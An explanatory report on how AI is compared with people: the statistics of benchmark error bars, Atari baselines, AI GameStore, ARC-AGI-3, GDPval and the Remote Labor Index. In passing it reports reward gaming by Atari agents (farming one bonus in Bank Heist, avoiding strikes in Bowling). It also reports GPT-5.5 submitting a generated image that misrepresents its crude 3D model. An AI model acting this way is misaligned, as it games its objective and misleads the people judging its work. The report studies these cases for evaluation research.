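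The covariance is positive when the AI and the people tend to do worse on the same tasks. Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, with a correlation of 0.5. If the AI and the people each do 100 tasks, the standard error of the average difference is 4.2 points when the tasks are different and 3.0 when they are the same, a reduction equal to that from doubling the number of tasks.

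Miller recommends paired comparisons for this reason. In his worked example, he also assumes a correlation of 0.5, but he mistakenly says that pairing reduces the variance by a third, when his formula gives a half. This mistake affects his estimate that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a three-point difference between two models four times in five. The corrected number is about 727.

Pairing works especially well with repeated runs. Wang considers HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and two models that each solve about half of them. Without pairing, the models must differ by 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing alone lowers that to 8, and pairing with many averaged runs lowers it to between 2 and 4. Pairing helps here because two AIs tend to fail on the same problems. The gain is probably smaller when comparing an AI with people,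 because some tasks that people find easy are hard for AI.

$R$ is a paired measure because it divides the scores task by task, so a bootstrap should keep the pairs together. In *EgoIntent* (2026), a test of understanding actions in video, each redraw samples from 32 source videos and keeps the human and AI answers about each video together. Checking only whether the separate AI and human intervals overlap ignores this pairing, and those intervals can overlap even when the paired difference is clear.

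### When the standard formula fails

Miller's error bars rely on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) reply in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many newer benchmarks are too small for this approximation to be reliable. Expert-written tasks are expensive, so specialised tests often have only tens or hundreds of them.

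They checked the formula with simulations. For each simulated test, they picked a true accuracy at random between 0% and 100%, generated results from it, calculated a 95% interval, and recorded whether the interval contained the true accuracy. They did this for 80,000 tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, and repeated the experiment five times. The intervals should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time, but did so only 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions, and even less often on smaller tests. Intervals from the ordinary bootstrap also contained it less than 95% of the time.

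The formula fails most obviously at the extremes. If an AI wins all five tasks in one occupation, the formula gives a win rate of 100% with a margin of error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternatives whose intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time in the simulations. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, would run from 57% to 100% in this example. A Bayesian interval, which starts by treating every win rate as equally likely and updates on the results, would have a lower limit of 54%.

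They also simulated grouped questions. On small tests, only a Bayesian method that modelled the groups worked properly, and Miller's adjustment for groups did not. The Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulated data came from the model it assumes. When they changed the assumptions behind the simulated data, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the standard ones.

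Miller and Bowyer and colleagues disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Miller advises that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, and Bowyer and colleagues accept the standard formula for tests with thousands of questions. For a score of 84.9% on 220 tasks, the Wilson interval is 79.6% to 89.0%, barely different from the standard one. The choice of formula matters much more when the 220 tasks are split by occupation.

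### What no interval covers

These intervals measure only the uncertainty that comes from random sampling. Burnell and colleagues count poorly designed tasks and contaminated data as further sources of uncertainty, and neither shrinks as the sample grows. A larger sample also doesn't correct the error from a sampling frame that leaves out the work AI does worst. In the earlier example of leaked questions, an AI that could do 60% of tasks scored 80%. With 220 tasks, the 95% interval would be about 75% to 85%, which excludes the true 60%. With 10,000 tasks, it would narrow to 79% to 81% and still exclude it.

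Ordinary intervals are also valid only if the AI wasn't chosen for its score. Headlines about AI beating people usually cite the best of many models, and the top model's score probably reflects luck as well as ability. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) estimates that this selection inflates the top score on SWE-bench Verified by a little over one point. Testing the top model again on new tasks would remove the bias.

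Graders also introduce errors. Human experts grading *GDPval* agreed with each other 71% of the time. Random disagreements average out over many graders, but a shared preference, such as for neat formatting, does not. In the detective study, GPT-4.1 marked everyone's answers, including its own. Leelawat and Griffin found that it agreed with human markers 87.4% of the time, almost as often as the markers agreed with each other (88.6%). But the experimenters wrote the answers used for this check, so it didn't test whether GPT-4.1 favours AI-written answers. Any such bias would shift GPT-4.1's percentile without widening the interval.

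A difference can be statistically clear but misleading if the answer key is faulty. *HUME* (2025) compares people and models on sorting and matching texts. The best model scored 75.4 on classifying emotions, and people scored 45.8, with an interval of 32.6 to 59.7. But the human annotators often disagreed about the right label. Their agreement was 0.39, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. As on the older language tests, the model may have learned the quirks of the labels. Adding more questions with the same kind of labels would narrow the interval, but it wouldn't show whether the model had learned those quirks.

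## What have comparisons on video games found?

One of the first widely cited claims that a single AI method had reached human level on many tasks came from work on Atari games. In 2015, researchers at Google DeepMind published a program called the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned 49 games by reinforcement learning (trial and error), using only the screen's pixels and the score. They used the same algorithm and settings for every game, and reported that DQN played at a level comparable to a professional games tester's.

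The human scores in that comparison came from one tester, who practised each game for about two hours and then played it about 20 times, with the sound off and for at most five minutes each time. The human score for each game was the average of those attempts. DQN scored more than 75% of the human score on 29 of the 49 games, which was the basis for calling its performance "comparable".

Later papers kept this kind of baseline, and some describe 100% as average human performance, although the average is over one tester's attempts rather than over different people. A professional tester probably learns an unfamiliar game faster than most adults, but many adults would keep improving after two hours. We therefore can't infer from the baseline how the median person would do, with or without more practice.

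### Medians in the thousands, and games at zero

Scores rose quickly after DQN. Rainbow, a program that combined six improvements to DQN, had a median human-normalised score of about 200%, according to *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019). Within a few years the best medians were about ten times higher. *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) compared several of these programs on the 57 games that had become the standard set.

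| Program | Median | Mean | Mean, capped at 100% | Games above the human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuZero | 2,382% | 5,662% | 89.9% | 51 |
| R2D2, adjusting its own settings | 2,358% | 5,462% | 96.9% | 54 |
| R2D2 | 1,936% | 4,622% | 94.3% | 52 |
| Agent57 | 1,933% | 4,766% | 100% | 57 |
| Never Give Up | 1,360% | 3,422% | 95.1% | 51 |

MuZero has the highest median and the lowest capped mean. It scored 27,469% in Beam Rider, a shooting game, but did no better than random play in Venture, where the player explores a dungeon. Agent57 has a lower median than three of the other programs, but it is the only one to beat the human baseline on every game.

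The capped means in the table also show how far each program fell below the human score on the games it failed. MuZero and Never Give Up each failed six games. MuZero's capped mean of 89.9% over 57 games means that its shortfalls add up to about 575 percentage points, or 96 per failed game, so it averaged only about 4% of the human score on those six. The same calculation gives Never Give Up an average of about 53%. MuZero typically learned a game very well or not at all, which its median and its count of 51 games don't show.

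These are also peak results, except for MuZero's scores, which come from its own paper. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues averaged each program's score over several training runs, then reported the highest average reached at any point in training. Toromanoff and colleagues object to reporting peak results this way because it rewards lucky fluctuations.

### Why the last few games took so long

These programs learn from rewards, and they failed at games in which rewards are rare or delayed. In Venture or Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a program may have to perform hundreds of correct actions before it scores its first point. In Skiing, the player gets no score until the end of the run, when the game adds a five-second penalty for every gate missed. The program then has to work out which of thousands of earlier movements led to the penalties.

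Agent57 handles this by learning 32 strategies at once, which differ in how much they favor exploring unfamiliar situations over collecting points and in how much weight they give to distant rewards. A controller tracks which strategies have recently scored well in the current game and uses those more often. One fixed setting would not have been enough, because when Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues gave R2D2 a very long horizon, it beat the human baseline in Skiing but became unstable across the full set of games.

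Agent57 is one learning method that the researchers applied to each game separately, so despite its name, no single trained player knew all 57 games. It passed the baseline on 51 games within 5 billion frames of play, but needed 78 billion for Skiing. At the console's 60 frames per second, the conversion that Fan uses, 78 billion frames is about 41 years of continuous play, or 180,000 times as long as the tester's practice.

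Two hours of practice on an Atari game isn't the same for a person as for a program that begins with random button presses, because the person draws on a lifetime of knowledge and already suspects that ladders are for climbing and skulls should be avoided. Still, a final score that ignores a system's 41 years of practice is little help in judging how quickly it can learn a new task.

*Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents an agent called MEME that passed the human baseline on every game with about a two-hundredth of the play Agent57 needed, which would cut 41 years to about two and a half months. The saving varied by game. In Asterix, MEME scored about 862,000 after 200 million frames, more than Agent57's 763,000 after 90 billion. In Beam Rider, it scored about 69,000 after 200 million frames, far below Agent57's 284,000 after 90 billion.

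### How much better the best people are

Skiing was also hard to pass because the human score was unusually good. Random play scores −17,098, the human baseline is −4,337, and a perfect run scores −3,272. The person had covered 92% of the distance from random play to a perfect run, so a perfect program would get a human-normalised score of only 108%.

In most games, players can score much further above the baseline. Toromanoff and colleagues, who call it a "beginner" baseline, collected the human world records for 58 Atari games from the website Twin Galaxies. On the usual scale, the median record is about 4,400%. MuZero's median is 2,382%, roughly half of that, though the two sets of games differ slightly.

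They then rescaled the scores so that the world record counted as 100%. Rainbow-IQN, their improved version of Rainbow, had a median of 3.1% and beat the record in 4 of the 58 games. Programs of that generation tended to find a small, steady source of points and stop exploring. In Bank Heist, the program kept collecting the same bonus until time ran out. In Bowling, it learned to avoid strikes because the training method shrank all large rewards to the size of small ones, which made knocking pins down one at a time seem to earn more reward.

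The test conditions also changed the results. In the Atari emulator, the same button presses always lead to the same outcome, so a program can succeed by memorising a sequence. Toromanoff and colleagues made the emulator repeat the previous action a quarter of the time, which makes memorised sequences unreliable. They also removed the signal that a life had been lost, and made the program choose from all 18 joystick actions instead of only the useful ones. Under these rules, Rainbow's median fell from 4.2% of the record to 2.6%.

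Time limits also affect the comparison. In easy games such as Atlantis, where a good program never dies, the score rises roughly in proportion to the time allowed. A program with 30 minutes will score about six times as much as one with five, so its score can't fairly be compared with a five-minute human score. The human records took several hours of play. Rainbow-IQN beat four of them with no time limit and none with a five-minute limit.

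Later programs have come closer to the records. By Fan's figures, Agent57's mean is 126% of the world record, but a few very high scores can raise a mean that far. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that LBC, a newer program, has a mean of more than 10,000% on the usual human scale. On a scale where the world record is 100% and each game is capped at 200%, LBC's mean is 77%. The book-length review concludes that claims of superhuman play on Atari hold only against the human baseline with two hours of practice.

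World records are no better a guide to how ordinary people play than the professional tester's scores. Each record belongs to the best of many enthusiasts, usually someone who has specialised in that game. Atari research therefore has two human standards, one set by a briefly trained professional and the other by champions, and neither represents the median person.

### AI GameStore: a hundred unfamiliar games

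Ying and colleagues compared AI directly with the median player. The models they tested in AI GameStore were general-purpose and had no practice on the games, unlike Atari programs, which practise one game for a very long time.

The researchers began with 7,500 titles from the App Store's top 100 lists in five categories and 15 countries, and added more from Steam, a shop for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then scored these for suitability, which ruled out games that need special knowledge, such as poker, and left 100.

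Copyright prevented the researchers from using the originals, so they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write a simplified version of each game from a description. Automated tests checked for bugs, then the researchers played each game and asked for corrections, on average 4.7 times. To check that the copies resembled the originals, they asked 25 people to play copies of the ten public games and watch clips of other games. On a scale from 0 to 100, the participants rated the similarity between the rules of a copy and its original at 85.6, compared with 16.8 for an unrelated game.

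The 106 human players came from Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Each person played ten games, each once for 120 seconds, so any learning had to happen in that time. The median human score on each game counts as 100%.

The seven models came from five companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B, the Pro and Flash versions of Google's Gemini 2.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini. Each played every game three times. Since none could respond in real time, the harness paused the game after every second of play. During each pause, the model received recent screenshots, its own notes and a description of the game, and chose which keys to press in each fifth of the next second. Two minutes of play often took a model 20 minutes or more.

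The best model reached 8.5% of the median person's score, measured as a geometric mean over the 100 games. A table in the appendix gives 8.3% for the top model, GPT-5.2, with a 95% interval from 5.9% to 11.3%. The weakest model, Qwen3-VL-32B, reached 4.7%. The differences among the top six were not statistically significant.

Few games had scores close to the average. On 30–40% of games, models scored less than 1% of the human median. On most of the others, they scored between 10% and 30% of the median. Some models beat the median person on a handful of easy games that need only a simple strategy and quick execution. Ying and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 repeatedly trying the same forbidden move in a puzzle about pouring coloured liquids. People also try this move at first but soon stop. In a copy of Angry Birds, GPT-5.2 often fired away from the target.

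The top models did about as badly when Ying and colleagues looked only at games that need little precise timing, which suggests that slow reactions aren't the main reason for their low scores. Reaction speed could still matter in other games, because a model that commits to its next second of key presses can't respond to a surprise halfway through. The models did worst on games that demand memory, planning or working out hidden rules, and scores fell as a game demanded more abilities at once. These breakdowns rest on small groups of games, with planning the main demand in only four and memory in none.

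The scoring formula divides a model's score by the human median. Unlike the formula used for Atari, it doesn't subtract the score of random play, so part of a 10% or 20% result may be points that random key presses would also have earned.

### How the floor affects the result

Ying and colleagues count every score below 1% of the human median as 1% to keep zeros out of the geometric mean. This floor has a large effect on the mean when a third of the games are counted as 1%.

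Suppose an AI scores nothing on 35 of 100 games and 25% of the median person's score on the other 65. With a floor of $f$ percent, its geometric mean is

$$f^{0.35} \times 25^{0.65}.$$

| Floor | Geometric mean | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.6% | 16.3% | 25% |
| 1% | 8.1% | 16.6% | 25% |
| 10% | 18.1% | 19.8% | 25% |

The AI plays the same in all three rows, but its geometric mean is five times as high in the last row as in the first. Its median is unchanged. With the floor at 1%, the geometric mean is 8.1%, close to the result for the best real model, although this AI doesn't score 8% on any game.

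Lowering the floor tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, would multiply the geometric mean by $10^{-0.3}$ if 30% of the scores are zero, and by $10^{-0.4}$ if 40% are. The best model's 8.5% would fall to between 3.4% and 4.3%. Nothing in the data makes 1% a better floor than 0.1%, so the pattern of scores matters more than the exact mean. The models scored almost nothing on a third of the games and well below the median person on most of the rest, which puts them far behind people whichever floor is used.

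The floor also hides some progress. Improving from 0.01% to 0.9% on a game doesn't raise an AI's geometric mean, but improving from 1% to 10% raises it as much as improving from 10% to 100%.

### ARC-AGI-3: from half a percent to 62.7%

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, also uses unfamiliar games, but the player gets no instructions. A person or an AI has to press keys, watch what changes, and work out both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize compares systems with people by actions instead of points. It counts the actions a system needs to complete each level and compares this with a human baseline, which is now the median player's count. A system that finishes a level after a long, aimless search therefore scores lower than one that finishes it efficiently.

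Buntz (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* that every leading model scored below 1% at launch, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest at 0.50%. People had solved every game. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which treats all developers' models alike, and 99.9% with an adapter made for OpenAI's models. In one run with the adapter, it used fewer actions than the median player on 96% of the levels it completed, and on average 51.7% fewer.

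Both harnesses used the same model, so the 37-point gap between them does not reflect a difference between models. The adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one call to the next. Without it, the model loses some of its earlier reasoning each time it chooses an action. The adapter also reduced the cost of the test from $26,098 to $18,817.

Which score to use depends on the comparison. The standard harness is better for ranking models from different companies, since no company gets special software. For a comparison with people, there is a good argument for the adapter, because human players remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. With the adapter, the result measures OpenAI's whole system, as Burnell and colleagues' approach to testing would recommend, but a customer who uses the model without that software may get a score closer to 62.7%.

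### Why 8.5% and 99.9% don't conflict

On AI GameStore, AI models scored less than a tenth of what the median person did, while on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra finished levels in half the median player's actions. Most of that difference could be due to the models' dates. Ying and colleagues' seven models are all from 2025, and GPT-6 Astra is from September 2026. Models from early 2026 did even worse on ARC-AGI-3 than the 8.5% on AI GameStore.

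Claude Opus 4.6 took both tests, which allows a rough comparison between them. In March it had the top score on ARC-AGI-3, 0.50%. Ying and colleagues also ran it on their ten public games using Claude Code, Anthropic's software for letting a model work through long tasks, and it scored 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 5.9% on the same games with the ordinary harness. Ying and colleagues treat the improvement as evidence that better software around a model can raise its score, but the model changed too, so either change could explain it. The improvement could also be partly luck, since there were only ten games and the interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.1% to 16.9%.

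The scores of 12.5% on AI GameStore and 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 don't show that AI GameStore is easier, because they measure different things. The AI GameStore score is based on points earned in two minutes, and the ARC-AGI-3 score on the number of actions needed to finish a level. AI GameStore also has a minimum score, so a model that never pressed a key would still get at least 1%, twice what the best model got on ARC-AGI-3 at launch.

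The rise on ARC-AGI-3 shows that a score near zero can be out of date within six months, so the 8.5% shouldn't be quoted as the state of AI in late 2026. But the rise doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra would beat the median person on AI GameStore. ARC Prize cautions that its games are bounded and deterministic, and that a perfect score on them would not prove general intelligence. AI GameStore has 100 games, and 45 of them require quick reactions to a moving scene, which ARC-AGI-3's count of actions doesn't measure. Ying and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra. A fair test would run it on their 90 private games, first under the original pausing rule and then without pauses, because the human players never had them.

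## What have comparisons on samples of paid work found?

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 produced work at least as good as a professional's in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, which uses tasks that professionals wrote for the test. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the same model completed 6.3% of projects to a professional's standard on the Remote Labor Index, which mostly uses freelance projects that people had already completed. In both tests, people compared the AI's finished work with a professional's. Researchers at MIT ran a larger study in which workers graded AI answers with no human answer for comparison.

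### GDPval: tasks written by experienced professionals

OpenAI chose GDPval's occupations from the nine sectors that each produce more than 5% of US GDP, taking about five high-wage, mostly digital occupations from each. It used GPT-4o to classify every task that O\*NET lists for an occupation as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, with tasks weighted by O\*NET's ratings of relevance, importance and frequency. People in the 44 chosen occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

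OpenAI then recruited professionals with at least four years' experience (14 on average) to write tasks based on their own work. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) describe some of the public tasks. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote in Excel for a prospective client. In another, a supervisor at a firm of private investigators turns two field reports into a single report on an insurance claim.

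The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. Each task has a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's finished work. Professionals need seven hours on average to complete one.

The tasks also had to be self-contained. OpenAI left out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, confidential personal data, proprietary software or conversation with other people, and it put the full context in each request. Finding out what someone wants can be much of a job. According to *GDPval*, models did worse when OpenAI gave them less context, so the scores probably overstate how well the models would handle a vague request from a manager.

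Experts from the relevant occupations judged the AI's work on 220 of the tasks. Each judge read the request and the files, and ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The judges could sometimes have guessed which work came from an AI, because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

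Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, in 2025, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. It was particularly good at layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of bad formatting, some of which was easy to fix. More than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. OpenAI used a general prompt to have GPT-5 check its files as images, which eliminated the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points.

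The best score by February 2026 was 74%, for GPT-5.2 Pro. OpenAI's April table has GPT-5.5 at 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 at 80.3% and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 67.3%. OpenAI designed the test, sells at least three of the five highest-scoring models in the table, and published its rivals' scores as well as its own. It was willing to publish a rival's win at launch, but it doesn't say in the April announcement who judged the new comparisons or how many judges there were.

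### Why equal quality gives more than 50%

A win-or-tie rate of 50% sounds like parity between the AI and the professional, but parity is higher than that. Suppose two people do equally good work, and judges call a share $t$ of their comparisons a tie. Each person wins half of the rest, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

$$\frac{1-t}{2} + t = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

If 20% of comparisons are ties, parity is 60%. Claude Opus 4.1's 47.6% was therefore further behind the professionals than it appears.

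Brand and Burnham report wins and ties separately. GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons, tied 14% and lost 26%. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50%, tied 21% and lost 29%. Both won more often than they lost, and although their combined rates of wins and ties differ by only three points, their win rates differ by ten. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1% of its comparisons, so it also won more often than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties, a far higher share than for either version of GPT-5.2.

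### The Remote Labor Index: projects from a freelance market

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) started instead with finished work. Most of the researchers were at the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, or Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. They advertised on the freelance website Upwork for samples of past projects and recruited 358 freelancers, paying an average of $41 per sample. The freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours through the site.

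Upwork sorts jobs into 64 categories. Mazeika and colleagues dropped those that need physical work, those whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and those whose results judges couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. That left 43 categories, and the final 240 projects cover 23 of them. The researchers also excluded projects that require talking to the client. They found some projects outside Upwork and commissioned a few. (Their counts by source are 207, 7 and 33, which add up to 247 rather than 240.)

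One project was to make a 3D model of a pair of earbuds and five animations showing their features, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another was to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a given list of instruments. Projects took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average, but a few large ones raised these averages a lot, and the medians are 11.5 hours and $200.

Judges see the client's brief, the input files, the freelancer's work and the AI's. The AI succeeds if its work satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects on which it succeeds. Every project counts equally, whether it is a $200 logo or a $10,000 animation.

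Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that judges agreed 94.4% of the time, with a majority of three deciding each result. The judges on GDPval agreed only 71% of the time, but this doesn't show that the Remote Labor Index has more reliable judges. When nearly every project fails, judges agree often without much skill. If two judges each passed 3% of projects at random, they would agree on

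$$0.97^2 + 0.03^2 \approx 94.2\%$$

of them. To see whether judges can identify the rare successes, one would have to know how often they agree on the projects that at least one of them passed.

### From 2.5% to 15.8%

In October 2025, Manus had the highest automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, at 2.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.17%. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety published scores of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. It originally scored Fable 5 at 16.1%, the figure used in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*.

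These percentages represent small numbers of projects. Of the 240 projects, Manus completed 6, GPT-5.5 completed 15, Opus 4.8 completed 20 and Fable 5 completed about 38. The Wilson interval, described in an earlier section, runs from 3.8% to 10.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 11.8% to 21.0% for Fable 5. Fable 5's lead over the early agents is therefore too large to be luck, but the order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could easily be luck.

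The later models were also tested under better conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, agents in the first evaluations had one hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety now allows up to 24 hours and gives each model a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. A second AI agent reviews the work as a demanding client would, and the first revises it until the reviewer approves it or the money runs out.

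Some of the rise could therefore come from the harness. An earlier harness upgrade didn't raise scores much by itself, since Claude Opus 4.5 had more time and software than the first agents and still scored only 3.75%. But that upgrade was smaller. Running an older model such as Opus 4.5 in the current set-up would show how much of the improvement comes from the newer models.

### The MIT study: workers grade the answers

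*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) covered a much broader range of jobs. The researchers, from the research group MIT FutureTech, started with O\*NET's task descriptions and had GPT-4 estimate how much time a language model could save on each task. They kept tasks with an estimated saving of at least 10% and collected data on 6,648 of them. They then produced up to two concrete, text-only examples of each task, 12,078 in total. Five language models from a pool of 41 attempted each example.

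People with experience of the job first judged whether each example was realistic, and the researchers discarded those that weren't. The raters then scored each answer from 1 to 9 according to how a hypothetical manager would see it. A 7 means the answer meets the minimum requirements without edits, an 8 means it is comparable to an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better. The models scored at least 7 on 60% of the examples, at least 8 on 49.7%, and 9 on 27%.

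One might take the 49.7% to mean that AI has reached the average worker's level. The ratings can be treated as wins, ties and losses against the worker the rater has in mind, which makes them roughly comparable with GDPval's.

| | Better than the person | About the same | Worse | Rate at parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 models, MIT study | 27% | 22.7% | 50.3% | 61% |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting, GDPval | 50% | 21% | 29% | 60.5% |
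| GPT-5.2 Pro, GDPval | 60% | 14% | 26% | 57% |

By this count, the models in the MIT study lost nearly twice as often as they won. However, the 41 models include small and old ones. If any score of 7 or more counts as a success, leading models succeeded on about 60% of 1.5-hour tasks in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

GPT-4 screened out the tasks where a language model seemed useless, so the 60% describes tasks that AI was already likely to help with, not all the work people do. The models did worst on legal work, at 49.8%, and best on installation, maintenance and repair, at 69.0%. The study excludes purely physical tasks, so the 69.0% covers only the parts of those jobs that people can do in writing.

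The MIT study collected more than 60,000 ratings, about one for each answer. If most raters remember their colleagues' work as better than it was, the models' scores will be too low however many people take part.

### Which human each test uses

None of the three designs measures the median worker's performance, because that would require several people to do each task. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index have one human result for each task, and the MIT study has none.

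The human baseline in GDPval is one professional's finished work. These professionals are probably better than the typical member of their occupation, because OpenAI selected people with a record of promotion and recognition. They also had an advantage because the tasks were drawn from their own experience. GPT-5.5 would therefore probably score higher than 84.9% against median workers given the same requests.

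The Remote Labor Index compares AI work on each project with work that one freelancer was paid for. A freelancer asked for a sample of past work will probably send a good one, and Mazeika and colleagues then removed projects that didn't meet their standard and called the rest a "gold standard". A second freelancer given the same brief would presumably fail to match that work on some projects. An automation rate of 100% is therefore a stricter standard than the performance of a typical freelancer, who might score 60% or 90%.

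The MIT study refers directly to an average worker, but raters have to imagine that worker. The researchers could test how accurately raters do this by mixing real workers' answers, unlabeled, with the AI's. If raters scored most of the human answers at 7 or below, they would be holding the AI to a higher standard than the average worker meets.

### Why GPT-5.5 scores 84.9% on one test and 6.3% on the other

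No plausible sampling error could explain a gap of nearly 79 points, so the cause must lie in how the two tests differ.

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Field of work | Mostly research and writing | Mostly design, video, audio, 3D and architecture |
| Mean human time | 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Images, video, sound, 3D models |
| Information supplied | Everything needed | Everything needed |
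| Judges' question | Which work is better, or is it a tie? | Is the AI's work as good, and would a client accept it? |
| Harness for GPT-5.5 | OpenAI's research environment | Codex, with control of a desktop and an AI reviewer |
| Who ran the test | OpenAI | Center for AI Safety and Scale AI |

The field of work and the file types have the most evidence behind them. Language models are much better at text than at images, sound and 3D objects, and Brand and Burnham cite this weakness as one reason for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. The early failures fit this explanation. According to Scale Labs, 45.6% of failed projects contained amateurish work, such as childlike drawings, and 17.6% had technical problems, such as corrupt or empty files. The areas where agents succeeded included report writing and finding data, the kind of work GDPval contains, but also sound effects and logos,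 so the division between text and multimedia isn't perfect.

The field of work probably doesn't account for the whole gap between GPT-5.5's scores on GDPval (84.9%) and the Remote Labor Index (6.3%). If GPT-5.5 did as well on the Remote Labor Index's office-style projects as on GDPval, and failed at everything else, it would score 6.3% if only 7.4% of the projects were office-style (0.063 / 0.849 = 0.074). The real share is probably higher, because the index includes data analysis, administration and marketing as well as design. GPT-5.5 therefore probably does worse on the Remote Labor Index even where the work looks similar. A breakdown of its scores by type of project would settle this.

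Length is a weaker explanation than it seems. Remote Labor Index projects take about four times as long as GDPval tasks on average, but half of the projects take 11.5 hours or less. The Center for AI Safety also found that models' success rates did not fall as the human time required increased, and if anything rose slightly. Some work that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, is still too hard for AI, while AI can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. GPT-5.5 had only 15 successes, so a modest effect of length could have gone unnoticed, but not one large enough to explain the difference between 85% and 6%.

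The amount of information supplied can't explain much of the difference between the two tests' results either, because both give the AI everything it needs and neither allows questions. Complete instructions make both tests easier than ordinary work, but they may help less with design, since a brief can't fully describe what makes a drawing look professional. Mazeika and colleagues tried judging the projects with checklists of requirements and found that work could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

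The judging rule probably contributes, but we don't know how much. A GDPval judge only has to prefer the AI's work or find the two equal, so the AI can win with a flawed report if the professional's report is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI's work must also be acceptable to a client. The judges there know which piece is the freelancer's because they use it as the reference, while GDPval hides this from its judges as far as possible. People who know that an AI made something may look harder for faults. Brand and Burnham note that little is known about how either group of judges avoids relying on superficial qualities.

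The Center for AI Safety has some evidence of how much the choice of judge can affect results. It built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work, and adjusted the judge's strictness until it matched the human results for four earlier models. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. In one project, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge would notice this only by opening the 3D file. Still, the AI judge's 17.9% is much closer to 6.3% than to 84.9%.

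The harness affects scores, but the measured effects are all small compared with the gap. OpenAI's formatting prompt added five points to GPT-5's win rate on GDPval. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI works on Linux, where Photoshop and some other standard design programs don't run, so it has to use free alternatives. Brand and Burnham suspect that this lowered early scores. Professional tools might also help GPT-5.5, but only if it could use them well, and operating graphical programs is among the hardest tasks for current agents.

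OpenAI has also published the requests and reference files for GDPval's 220 graded tasks, while the Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private. Developers could have used the public tasks for practice, which might have raised GDPval scores. None of these studies tests that possibility.

The best-supported conclusion is that GPT-5.5 is good at self-contained office documents and poor at professional multimedia work, and that a stricter judging rule widens the gap. Researchers could measure the rule's effect by having the same judges assess GPT-5.5's GDPval documents under the Remote Labor Index's rule and its freelance projects under GDPval's rule.

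### When it pays to try the AI first

An automation rate of 6.3% does not mean that an AI can save 6.3% of the cost, because someone has to check its work. *GDPval* includes an analysis of this kind, in which an expert tries the AI and does the task personally if the result is unsatisfactory. Suppose the task takes the expert $T$ hours, checking the AI's attempt takes $c$ hours, and the attempt is good enough with probability $p$. The expected time is then

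$$c + (1-p)\,T,$$

which is less than $T$ only if $p$ is greater than $c/T$.

For a seven-hour task with one hour of checking, trying the AI first saves time only if $p$ exceeds 14%. If an expert accepted 84.9% of GPT-5.5's attempts, the average time would fall from seven hours to about two. For an 11.5-hour freelance project with the same hour of checking, the threshold is 8.7%. Trying GPT-5.5 first, at 6.3%, would waste about 17 minutes per project on average, while Fable 5, at 15.8%, would save about 50. A rise of only 9.5 percentage points can therefore make the AI worth trying.

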